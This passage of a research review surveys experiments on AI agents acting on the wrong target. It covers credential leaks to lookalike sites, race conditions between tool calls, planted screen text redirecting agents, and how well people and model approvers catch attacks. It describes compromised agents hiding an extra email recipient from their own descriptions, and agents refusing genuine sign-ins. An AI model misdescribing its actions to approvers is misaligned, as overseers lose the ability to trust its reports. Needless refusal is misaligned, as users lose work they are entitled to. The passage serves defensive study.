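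Tool servers, the programs that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol, have the same weakness. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that registries kept listing servers as active after their owners had deleted them. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days, and it also releases the old names of renamed accounts. A registry could reduce the risk by regularly checking that each account still exists and belongs to the same owner.

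*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed one registry of these servers for 89 days. In that time, 885 servers disappeared from the list at least once, but only 133, or 0.7% of the final total, were missing at the end. Nearly all the others came back byte-for-byte identical, which suggests temporary faults rather than new owners. The registry also ties each name to a verified GitHub account or web domain, so a stranger can't claim a lapsed name without controlling the account or domain behind it. This protection lasts as long as that account or domain keeps the same owner.

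Updates under an unchanged name are much more common. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that 41% of the servers in a registry had published more than one version, although the oldest record was only eleven months old. Most of these are presumably ordinary updates, but an approval tied only to the server's name would cover them all, which is the weakness Cursor fixed in version 1.3. Many of the servers are obscure (the median server has one star, a GitHub user's bookmark), so the share of servers that change is weak evidence of the share of users affected.

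### From human victims to agents

The success rate of address poisoning depends on how people copy addresses, what their wallets display and how much each attempt costs, so it can't be used to predict how often an agent would pay a lookalike. An agent that receives full addresses can compare all 40 digits, so the shortened display that misleads people need not mislead it. But if the agent checks an address against the transaction history, it is relying on a list that attackers can write to. Etherscan advises people to keep an address book and put private labels on the accounts they use. This amounts to a simple petname system, which an agent could also use.

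Agents' errors may also be more alike than people's. Yuan and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of seven set-ups. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a skill name, it gave its most frequent invention for that prompt 7.8 times out of ten on average. A mistake that a model makes consistently could affect many of its users, whereas someone who copies a wrong address usually makes one bad payment. Yuan and colleagues also published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code often invented. In an isolated test, the agent recommended that name and, when told to install it, found and installed their skill. This single trial shows that an invented name can lead to a real installation, but not how often this would happen.

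The findings on stale references need the least adjustment to apply to agents, because the error occurs when a system resolves the name, after someone has chosen it. A person, an automatic build system and an agent that follow the same link to a reclaimed repository will all receive the new owner's files. The consequences can be worse for an agent because it follows a skill's text as instructions, so whoever takes over the repository can direct the agent even if the skill contains no code.

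## Experiments on whether agents choose the right target

A ledger or registry records where an action went, but seldom which target the user meant. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide in advance which target is right, so they can count the agent's errors. The measured error rates depend on how hard the tasks are, so they don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Comparisons between methods on the same tasks are more informative.

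### Right tool, wrong target

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested agents on 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Each task had a simulated workplace containing possible targets, some of them easy to confuse. The models were Amazon Nova 2 Lite, Amazon Nova Premier, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and unspecified versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Each model attempted each task with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four of the methods required the agent to act, while the other two let it ask a question or decline.

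| Method | Could the agent decline? | Wrong target | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | No | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Offer only tools related to the request | No | 24.0% | 75.0% |
| Offer only tools needed for the next step | No | 25.7% | 74.3% |
| Retrieve possible targets first | No | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Confidence gate | Yes | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Gate that also records its evidence | Yes | 0.0% | 26.0% |

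No agent chose the wrong tool in any run.

Retrieving a list of possible targets didn't help at all. The list showed the agent that there were several people called Alex, but not which one the user meant.

The errors came mostly from a few tasks. The published rates imply that agents acting directly chose the wrong target in 78 of 300 runs, or 26%. Forty of those errors came from eight calendar tasks in which the right event depended on timing. Agents failed these every time. For example, they rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. Another 25 errors came from five tasks with no single right answer, where the agent had to act and any action counted as an error. Without those five tasks, the error rate is 19%, and without the calendar tasks as well, it is under 6%, so the overall rate depends heavily on which tasks the researchers included. When people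 or objects shared a name, as the two Jan Novaks do, the error rate was 20%.

### A threshold and a margin

The confidence gate is a rule for deciding when the agent knows enough to act. For each name in the request, the agent collects the possible targets and gives each a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well it fits. It may act on the best candidate only if two conditions hold:

- *s*(best) > *τ*, so the best candidate is a good match in its own right.
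- *s*(best) − *s*(second) > *δ*, so it is clearly better than the runner-up.

Suppose *τ* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.2. The scores below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Request | Jan in finance | Jan the supplier | Best score above 0.8? | Lead above 0.2? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send the report to Jan Novak" | 0.88 | 0.84 | Yes | No | Ask |
| "Send the report to Jan Novak in finance" | 0.95 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Send |
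| "Send the report to the person I met on Monday" | 0.55 | 0.20 | No | Yes | Ask |

A threshold alone would have let the first request through because both Jans match the name well, but the margin requirement blocks it. In the third request, one Jan is well ahead, but the evidence for either is weak.

In their experiment, Suresh Babu and Indukuri put the rule into the prompt and told the model to compare the candidates, without using numerical scores like these. Their results therefore show what happens when a model follows such an instruction, but not that a model can produce reliable scores.

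The gate eliminated wrong targets by making agents hold back in 68.3% of runs. Only 8.3% of runs had no single right answer. In another 60% of runs, the agent asked or declined even though the request and the workplace records contained enough information to identify the target. Agents acting directly completed 74% of runs, so in at least 42% of runs the gate stopped an agent that would have been right.

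Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate produced no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible target from the start. They also didn't test whether users could answer the questions correctly. A comparison with an ungated agent that could ask for help would have been fairer, because some of the baselines' errors occurred when they were forced to guess.

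### Passwords sent to the wrong site

An agent with a reliable record of the right target can check against it instead of guessing. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such a record makes when a website asks for a password. It gave agents made-up account details to protect for 15 invented services, such as banks and shops. In the directed tests, a user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in. Half of the 512 links led to the genuine service and half to a site that should not receive the password.

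The deceptive cases used eight cues:

- a misspelled domain
- a different ending, such as another top-level domain
- a numerical address in place of a name
- lookalike characters
- the service's name placed in front of someone else's domain
- a page for one service on another's site
- an unencrypted connection
- a browser warning about the site's certificate

The researchers counted a leak only when the agent submitted account information, regardless of what it had said about the site. They also counted genuine sign-ins that the agent failed to attempt, because an agent that refused every sign-in would never leak anything.

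The table gives leak rates in the directed tests. The first column covers all conditions together, and the others show four kinds of help.

| Model | All conditions | No guidance | General safety advice | Official domain and instruction to compare | Tool that checks the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 31.2% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 46.9% | 53.6% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
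| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 64.1% | 59.4% | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 71.9% | 70.3% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 83.9% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 62.5% |

Most of these companies have since released newer models, so the rates are somewhat out of date, but the differences between columns are more likely to last.

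General advice to act safely and use good judgement lowered the leak rate by less than 2 percentage points on average, and raised it for two models. Giving the models the official domain and telling them to compare against it lowered the rate by about 36 points. Five of the seven models also attempted more of the genuine sign-ins when they had the domain. GPT-5-mini failed to attempt 25.0% of genuine sign-ins without guidance and 1.6% with the official domain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that figure rose from 5.2% to 15.6%.

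### Caution with nothing to compare

Those results don't separate the effect of the domain from that of the instruction, because agents received both together. In another part of the experiment, Ahmed and colleagues varied the user's wording, which helps separate the two effects. In the cautious version, the user asked the agent to make sure the site was genuine before signing in.

This wording reduced leaks much more than the general advice did. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% with neutral wording to 9.4%, but the share of genuine sign-ins it missed rose from zero to 46.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 51.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 25.0%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash leaked less without missing any.

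The missed sign-ins occurred almost entirely when the agent had no official domain to check against. Opus 4.8 missed none under any wording when it had the domain or the checking tool. For GPT-5-mini, the published rates imply that at least nine in ten of the sign-ins it missed for cautious users came from conditions where it had neither. If a user asks an agent to verify a site and the agent has nothing to verify it against, refusing is reasonable. With the official domain, the agent could check the site and sign in.

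The test probably overstates how useful the official domain would be for famous companies, because its services are invented and a model may already remember a famous company's real domain from training. The test is closer to what an agent faces when it deals with a small supplier or a company's internal site.

### Why a matching hostname isn't enough

In the unencrypted cases, the hostname was correct but the address began with http instead of https, which meant the connection lacked a certificate's protection against interception. The rule in the prompt mentioned only the domain, so an agent could follow it fully and still send the password.

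Almost every model did worst on unencrypted connections. Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of the unencrypted cases but in only 9.4% of those with a misspelled domain. When Sonnet 5 had the official domain, it leaked in 12.5% of cases, exactly the share with an unencrypted connection, so it may have caught every other cue.

Ahmed and colleagues simulated the unencrypted connection by changing the displayed address, and nobody intercepted anything. Readers who consider an unencrypted connection a separate problem from a false site can exclude these cases, which would lower Sonnet 5's overall leak rate from 19.9% to about 10% and Opus 4.8's from 31.2% to about 23%. The fix is simple whether or not these cases are counted. The reference should include the whole origin, both scheme (https) and hostname, and the check should require a valid certificate.

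### Finding another way to the right site

In other tests in the benchmark, the agent reads an inbox without the user asking it to sign in anywhere. Every model still leaked information in some runs, though less often than when a user asked directly. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each leaked in 1.8% of the deceptive cases, but they failed to act on 63.8% and 88.3% of the genuine messages, respectively.

Sometimes a false message refers to a real need, such as a bill the user does owe. The safest response is to ignore the link and go to the service by a trusted route. Ahmed and colleagues tested this in 672 cases where the agent could find the right address in the user's account records or in an older, genuine email.

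GPT-5-mini did best, signing in at the right site without leaking anything in 27.7% of cases. It leaked in another 10.4%. The other models succeeded in 0% to 13.5% of cases. GPT-5-mini's success rate was 38.1% when the account record contained a full sign-in address and 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email. The address is more useful as a reference when the agent doesn't have to search for it or piece it together.

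Opus 4.8 never leaked and never signed in. In a slightly larger set of 768 cases, it referred the problem to the user or otherwise flagged it in 722. The benchmark scores this as failing the task, but many people would want an agent to do this when a fraudulent email about their bank account arrives. Agents seldom solve the problem alone, as the low recovery rates show, but they don't necessarily handle it badly.

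### Targets that change between tool calls

A correct comparison can become outdated before the agent acts. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in agents that use language models. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 tasks from an existing collection of simulated banking, travel, chat and office work, each with at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong looked for cases where one call reads something and a later call relies on it staying the same, and labelled 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable by hand.

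They tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rephrased the user's request to discourage separate checks. For example, "check whether the file exists, then open it" became an instruction to open the file only if it existed at that moment. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the calls.** GPT-4o labelled pairs of tools that could form a risky sequence, and a program watched for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
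- **Fusing tools.** The system replaced a risky pair with one combined tool. The average gap between the two calls fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in use, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans found by hand. A monitor that detects 14% of 55 would find about eight, so the 12% may include only the vulnerabilities that the monitor could detect.

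Nobody changed anything during these runs, so the study measured opportunities for the failure rather than actual failures. The largest effect was the shorter gap, but that offers limited protection because Borisov, Johnson and colleagues won races against much faster programs. In one of Lilienthal and Hong's examples, the agent had also already chosen the channel and the message before the combined tool read the list of channels again, so the second reading would help only if something compared it with the first.

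A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only one later paper on this kind of flaw. It missed *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026), which had already measured an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click in ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Xu also found that comparing screenshots before the click misses changes that leave the screen looking the same.

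The paper the review did find was by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*. They tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers, on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Their definition of the failure is close to identity substitution. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the target that action *a* reaches when the page is in state *s*. The agent chooses *a* while looking at state *s*₁, but the page is in state *s*₂ when the action runs. The failure occurs when

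Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

All ten agents failed in at least one of three situations: the layout moved, a value such as a price changed, or something such as a one-time code expired. These failures can happen without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load late and cover the spot where an agent is about to click.

Agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed when the layout moved, but many that referred to a page element, such as a particular button, did not. If the button was gone, the action usually failed instead of reaching something else, as it should with a stable identifier. Referring to the element didn't help when the button stayed in place and the price beside it rose from $500 to $700. An approval to buy, like an approval to run a script, has to cover the state the user judged, here the price, as well as the object.

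Jiang and colleagues then built a check that monitors the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. It reduces the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. But busy pages change constantly, and such a check can also stop safe actions.

### Who keeps the version number

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They simulated 16 kinds of system administration task, such as restarting jobs and granting access, and ran them on a real database. Each record had a version number that rose with every change. In the database tests, another program changed the record just before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit field, did not matter.

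With no check at the time of the write, 45.5% of actions in the scripted tests were unsafe. Refusing to write if the version number had changed prevented all of these, but also blocked 80% of the harmless cases. A second check tested the conditions that made the action safe, such as whether a data snapshot had passed validation. It blocked every unsafe action that its conditions covered and none of the harmless cases, but it missed all five hazards that the conditions left out. A system designer can therefore use the version check with little knowledge of the task, but the second check requires knowing which conditions to list.

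How well the version check worked also depended on where the expected version number came from. When the program running the tools recorded the number as the agent read the record, no unsafe action got through. When the model wrote the number into its own request, 4.9% of the actions were unsafe. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, which could happen to match the new version. One small model, Phi-4-mini, did this in 43.7% of its requests.

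The other models in the main test, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, were also small, but they copied the number much more reliably. A larger model might make this mistake only rarely, but the program already has the right number, so there is little reason to rely on the model's copy.

Zheng and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The models placed 87% of their requests in the highest of ten confidence bands, and their confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance. This shows why a gate like the one for the two Jans shouldn't use a model's stated confidence as its score without testing that score first. It isn't a fair test of confidence in general, because the models couldn't see the late changes.

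### How SA-CUA endorses a value

Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA, a system for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. It supplies trusted values to compare against and makes the comparison outside the model. One model, the planner, decides what to do from a screenshot that shows only the parts outsiders can't write to, such as menus, with the rest blacked out. A second model, the reader, sees the whole screen but can't act.

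If the planner needs a value from a hidden part of the screen, such as an email address, the value goes through a process called endorsement:

1. The planner asks the reader for a value of a specific type, such as an email address, a web address or a version number. The reader may not return free text.
2. The system stores the answer under a label. The planner can refer to the label but can't see the value.
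3. A component that hasn't seen the value works out what it should be from a trusted source. The source might be the user's instruction, a contact book, an approved website or what a model knew before the task began.
4. Ordinary code puts both values into a standard form and compares them exactly.
5. If they match, the planner may see the value and use it. If not, the value stays hidden, and the planner has to try another source or give up.

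Here, no model that has seen a package's name decides whether it matches, so naming a package "this-is-the-right-package" does not make it more likely to be accepted. This is stricter than asking a second model to approve an action after reading everything the first one read.

Some routes produce a set of acceptable values or a pattern instead of one exact value. If the user asks for any recent version of a program, for example, the code may check only that the value looks like a version number. This check keeps out an instruction disguised as a version number, but it doesn't identify the right version.

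One test closely resembles the Jan Novak story. A user asks the agent to reply to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and attach a confidential sales report. The inbox contains two messages signed Lisa Wong, and the more recent one is from an impostor. An ordinary agent replied to the impostor. SA-CUA looked up Lisa's address in the contact book and revealed only the message whose sender matched it exactly. Like a petname, this method relies on a record that the sender can't edit.

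The user doesn't always have to name the value. In another test, the user described a text editor plugin by what it does, and a forum thread recommended a false copy. The system's independent answer didn't match the address in the thread. A GitHub search then confirmed the original repository, which the agent installed. A description still has to be specific enough to check. SA-CUA sends back requests such as "follow the instructions on screen" because they leave every choice to whoever wrote the screen.

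### Attack and completion rates

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design whose planner writes the whole plan before seeing the screen. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. In the first three rows, each cell gives the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded at least once in three runs, followed by the average share of tasks completed. The last two rows cover tests without attacks, so they show only the completion share.

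| Task set | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks that don't depend on the planted text | 4.8% / 81.7% | 0% / 61.1% | 0% / 88.9% |
| 65 tasks with a harmful step among the useful instructions | 46.2% / 95.4% | 0% / 18.5% | 0% / 86.2% |
| 78 tasks in which the attack replaces a value | 43.6% / 53.4% | 0% / 18.8% | 0% / 50.9% |
| 36 ordinary desktop tasks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
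| 99 ordinary web tasks | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

With GPT-5.6-Luna as planner, SA-CUA again stopped every attack and completed 69.2% of the tasks with a replaced value, compared with 60.3% for the unprotected agent. The planted text was fixed before each run, so these results don't show how SA-CUA would perform against an attacker who studied it and adapted. Its design does give such an attacker little to exploit.

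Hiding the planted text, rather than endorsement, prevented most attacks. In a separate run, Seip and colleagues kept the blacked-out screenshots but removed endorsement and the rule against clicking on hidden parts of the screen. Attacks succeeded in only one of the 65 tasks with a harmful step and three of the 78 with a replaced value. Endorsement and the clicking rule stopped the few attacks that worked through a single false value.

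Completion rates vary widely between programs. SA-CUA with Qwen3.8-27B completed 83% of the replaced-value tasks on a copy of the forum Reddit, but only 8% of those in the mail program Thunderbird. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 36% of the mail tasks. The agent often couldn't tell which hidden message or button it needed. The planner also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an unprotected agent, and cost 4.2 times as much after discounts for repeated text.

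Seip and colleagues also tried ten of their hardest attacks on newer models with Anthropic's standard protections. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending the sales report to the impostor. Ten tasks are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe, because a model that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about once in every eighteen runs of the full set.

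### When there is no trusted record

SA-CUA's protection depends on a list of trusted websites and contacts that the user sets up beforehand. Seip and colleagues assume that no attacker has taken over any of them. Although anyone can publish on GitHub, they also treat it as a trusted reference for some tasks because the agent otherwise couldn't confirm which repository the user meant.

The system also can't endorse a value that appears only in an untrusted place. One of the ordinary web tasks asks the agent to send $100 to a shop using "the correct account number for the recipient". The number is on a page that outsiders could have changed, and the agent has no other record of it. The unprotected agent copied the number and completed the task, but SA-CUA did not, which is correct under its rules even though the number was genuine. A first payment to a new supplier poses the same problem,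 which a better model would not solve.

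## Experiments on what approvers notice

When an agent has no trusted record of a target, it can ask the user for approval, and the user has to notice if the request names the wrong one. Some products give this job to a second model. Most of the evidence on how well people do it comes from pre-agent experiments on web addresses and encryption keys, while the evidence on models is very recent.

### Reading a web address

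Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020), in *What is this URL's Destination?*, asked 1,929 people where various web addresses would lead. Twelve of the addresses combined an organisation's name with a filler word. In six, the organisation owned the domain, as in profile.facebook.com. In the other six, its name was a label in front of someone else's domain, as in facebook.profile.com. On average, participants got 5.2 of the first six right and 1.2 of the second six.

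People could get the higher score without knowing how to read an address, because always picking the organisation's name would get all six of those addresses right and the other six wrong. Almost a third of participants did this, and only 8.3% got all twelve right. Experience helped a little, as the heaviest users of technology were right about 25.4% of the misleading addresses, compared with 15.9% for the group with the least coding experience. The test was easier than many real cases because the twelve addresses were short and all ended in .com.

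People tend to overestimate their ability to spot lookalikes. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar et al., 2020) found that users were confident they could identify a site from its address but were vulnerable to several ways of disguising it. Many people don't check the address at all. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), participants handled emails that included phishing messages. Only twice in the study did someone hover over a phishing link to see where it led, and both times they reported the email.

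People judge web addresses more accurately when the display explains them. In *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021) had 153 people judge whether addresses were safe. They were right 65% of the time when the display highlighted the domain, 83% with a short summary of the address's features and 93% with a full report. A full report might suit an occasional large payment, but few people would read one for every approval prompt from a coding agent.

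Another approach is to make the user state what they expect. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) describes tasks in which people highlight or type the domain of a link. With phishing links, the most common mistake, at 45% to 50% of all mistakes, was to give the domain of the impersonated company. For example, a user shown paypal.com-login.com answers paypal.com, although the real domain is com-login.com. This mistake is useful because software can compare the answer with the real domain and point out the difference. An approval screen could similarly ask the user for the recipient's address, which would give the program some evidence of what the user meant.

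### Comparing keys and other long strings

Users of encrypted messaging can check each other's public keys by comparing fingerprints, which are short digests of the keys. Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, showed 1,047 people pairs of fingerprints, one on a business card and one on a phone, and asked whether they matched. Each person made 40 comparisons, including four near-matches in which the fingerprints agreed at both ends and in part of the middle, much like the lookalike addresses in Ethereum payment histories.

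| Format | Near-matches missed | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal digits | 10.4% | 0.5% | 11.2 s |
| Unrelated words (PGP list) | 8.8% | 0.5% | 13.0 s |
| Letters and digits (Base32) | 8.5% | 2.6% | 10.2 s |
| Decimal digits | 6.3% | 0.3% | 10.6 s |
| Unrelated words (Peerio list) | 5.8% | 0.4% | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 1.5% | 12.3 s |

Encoding the digest as nonsense sentences instead of hexadecimal cut misses by more than two thirds and added about a second to each comparison. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

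An approver would probably do worse than these participants, who knew they were looking for mismatches. Dechand and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed to notice a completely different fingerprint. In a pilot, people detected more near-matches when these came up more often, but an approver may see hundreds of correct requests for every wrong one. Nobody in the main experiment caught a near-match in under four seconds, and many people spend less time than that on a familiar prompt.

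The format can matter even more than the table suggests. *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* describes an experiment in which 661 people compared fingerprints in eight formats. A simulated attack succeeded 6% of the time in the best configuration and 72% in the worst. Some people never compare the fingerprints at all. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) cites a study of the messaging app Signal in which 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify a contact's key.

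These error rates matter mainly when a program can't make the comparison because it has no access to the trusted copy, for example when a user phones a new supplier, who reads out an account number.

### Judging what an agent proposes

A user answering an approval prompt also has to judge whether they wanted the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave people without a software background a simulated day with an assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action and spent about eight seconds on each. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions, or 40%.

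The prompts accurately described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, so these approvals weren't failures to see the target. Not all of the approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have thought it was a good idea. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the unrequested actions. About a third of the group let the assistant buy a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for, and seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

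Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the system referred to them. Yan recruited part of this group separately, and each person saw a different set of prompts, so the rules may not have caused the higher rate. But the result gives reason to doubt that showing people fewer prompts is enough to make them read the ones that remain.

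People seem to notice even less when an attacker has taken control of the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), by Li, Dai and colleagues, 303 people worked with compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or handling email. Only 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% had felt confident they could perceive risks from AI. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Many of these attacks did not involve a wrong target, so the figures are only a rough guide to identity substitution. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and make the facts quick to check.

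Poor prompts can make harmful actions harder to notice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often unclear prompts cause harm.

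*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that restates the user's intent and spells out the consequence of the exact action. Reviewers who used it understood the request better and decided faster than those who saw the same evidence in a log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be confident about that difference.

### What acceptance rates leave out

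Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. These rates don't account for how many of the requests deserved refusal, so they don't establish that people approve without reading, although they are often taken to show this.

Let *q* be the share of requests that a careful user would refuse, *d* the share of those that the actual user refuses, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the user refuses anyway. The overall refusal rate is then

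*r* = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

Very different users can produce a refusal rate of 3%. The values below are invented for illustration.

| User | Requests that deserve refusal (*q*) | Of those, refused (*d*) | Acceptable requests refused (*f*) | Refusal rate (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Refuses at random | Any share | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Catches about one bad request in seven | 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 3% |

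The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read some dialogs. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so the comparison is weak evidence that they neglect the commands.

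Measuring *d* directly requires planting requests that should be refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

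The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the set-up may have made people look worse than they are, because the testers were working in someone else's test environment with none of their own files at risk. Still, the gap is so large that these objections probably don't explain all of it. A more important limit here is that the test used clearly dangerous commands, which look wrong by themselves. Both the testers and the classifier might have more often missed an email to the wrong Jan Novak, since it looks like any other email.

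Yan's participants refused 60% of the unrequested actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two experiments differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unrequested, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command. The pilot by Dechand and colleagues also suggests this. If this explanation is right, an experiment with frequent attacks will overstate how well people catch rare ones.

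### Fifteen models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies as approvers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model received the user's original request and a proposed action, which it had to approve or deny. Of the 34 proposed actions, 23 were attacks and 11 were harmless, though some of the harmless ones looked a little unusual. The models saw each action in three forms: the agent's own description, a card that trusted code had built from the actual tool call, and the same card with the agent's explanation added. Every model judged each form four times, making 6,120 decisions in total.

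The models refused 30% of the attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the card with the explanation. The best model refused 52% from the description, while the worst refused 90% from the card, so the source of the text mattered more than the choice of model.

In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address without mentioning it in its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. The description contained no evidence of the second recipient, so a more capable model would have done no better. For the same reason, when the models saw only the description, they caught none of the attacks that added a recipient, misdescribed the action or hid part of it off the screen. They caught all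 of these when they saw the card.

The models refused none of the harmless requests when judging from the description, but 16% when judging from the card. Most of these refusals were an artefact of the test, because Kodathala and colleagues had used placeholder text for message bodies to avoid real content, and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models gave the placeholder as the reason, for instance because the agent was about to send it in place of the report. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The catch rate for attacks would still be high, at 92%, if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

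Although the experiment collected thousands of decisions, it used only 23 attacks, all written by the researchers, with no more than three of any kind. The result is strong evidence that a description written by the agent is a poor basis for approval, but weaker evidence that the card would stop 98% of attacks in practice.

The paper also simulates human approvers, using error rates that the researchers assumed. For example, one simulated approver misses a change in the first part of an email address 20% of the time. One set of attacks succeeds 3% of the time when the simulated approver compares everything on the card with the task, and 54% of the time when the approver believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. The 54% rate is no lower than the rate without the card. Kodathala and colleagues recruited no human participants, so these figures don't measure how often people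 catch attacks.

In Anthropic's test on actions from real work, its classifier missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. An approver could make a similar mistake about a target by seeing that the user authorised an email to Jan Novak and not checking which Jan Novak the user meant.

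### Lookalikes and plausible substitutes

In the experiment by Kodathala and colleagues, models caught 96% of the lookalike web hosts even when working from the agent's description. These hosts had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, or the digit 1 in place of the letter l. A model receives characters as codes, not shapes, so a Cyrillic letter in an English name stands out.

This worked only because the agent's description repeated the suspicious host. An agent under an attacker's control could have written the genuine name instead, leaving the models with nothing to notice, as with the hidden recipient.

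Plausible substitutes were the hardest attacks to catch from the card, at 88%. In these, the target was visibly different but looked ordinary, such as an account number with two digits swapped or a host with a hyphen where the genuine one has a dot. An approver can detect the swapped digits only by comparing the account number with the right one, digit by digit. Some of the models accepted the substitute even though they were given the user's request.

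Plausible targets therefore pose a different problem from lookalikes. A lookalike may contain an odd character that reveals the deception, but a plausible target would be acceptable in some other request, so nobody can tell from the name alone that it is wrong here. The other Jan Novak's email address, for example, is plausible even if it looks nothing like the colleague's. Exact comparison with a trusted record, such as the official domains in CredLeakBench, detects both kinds of error.

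### Names that vouch for themselves

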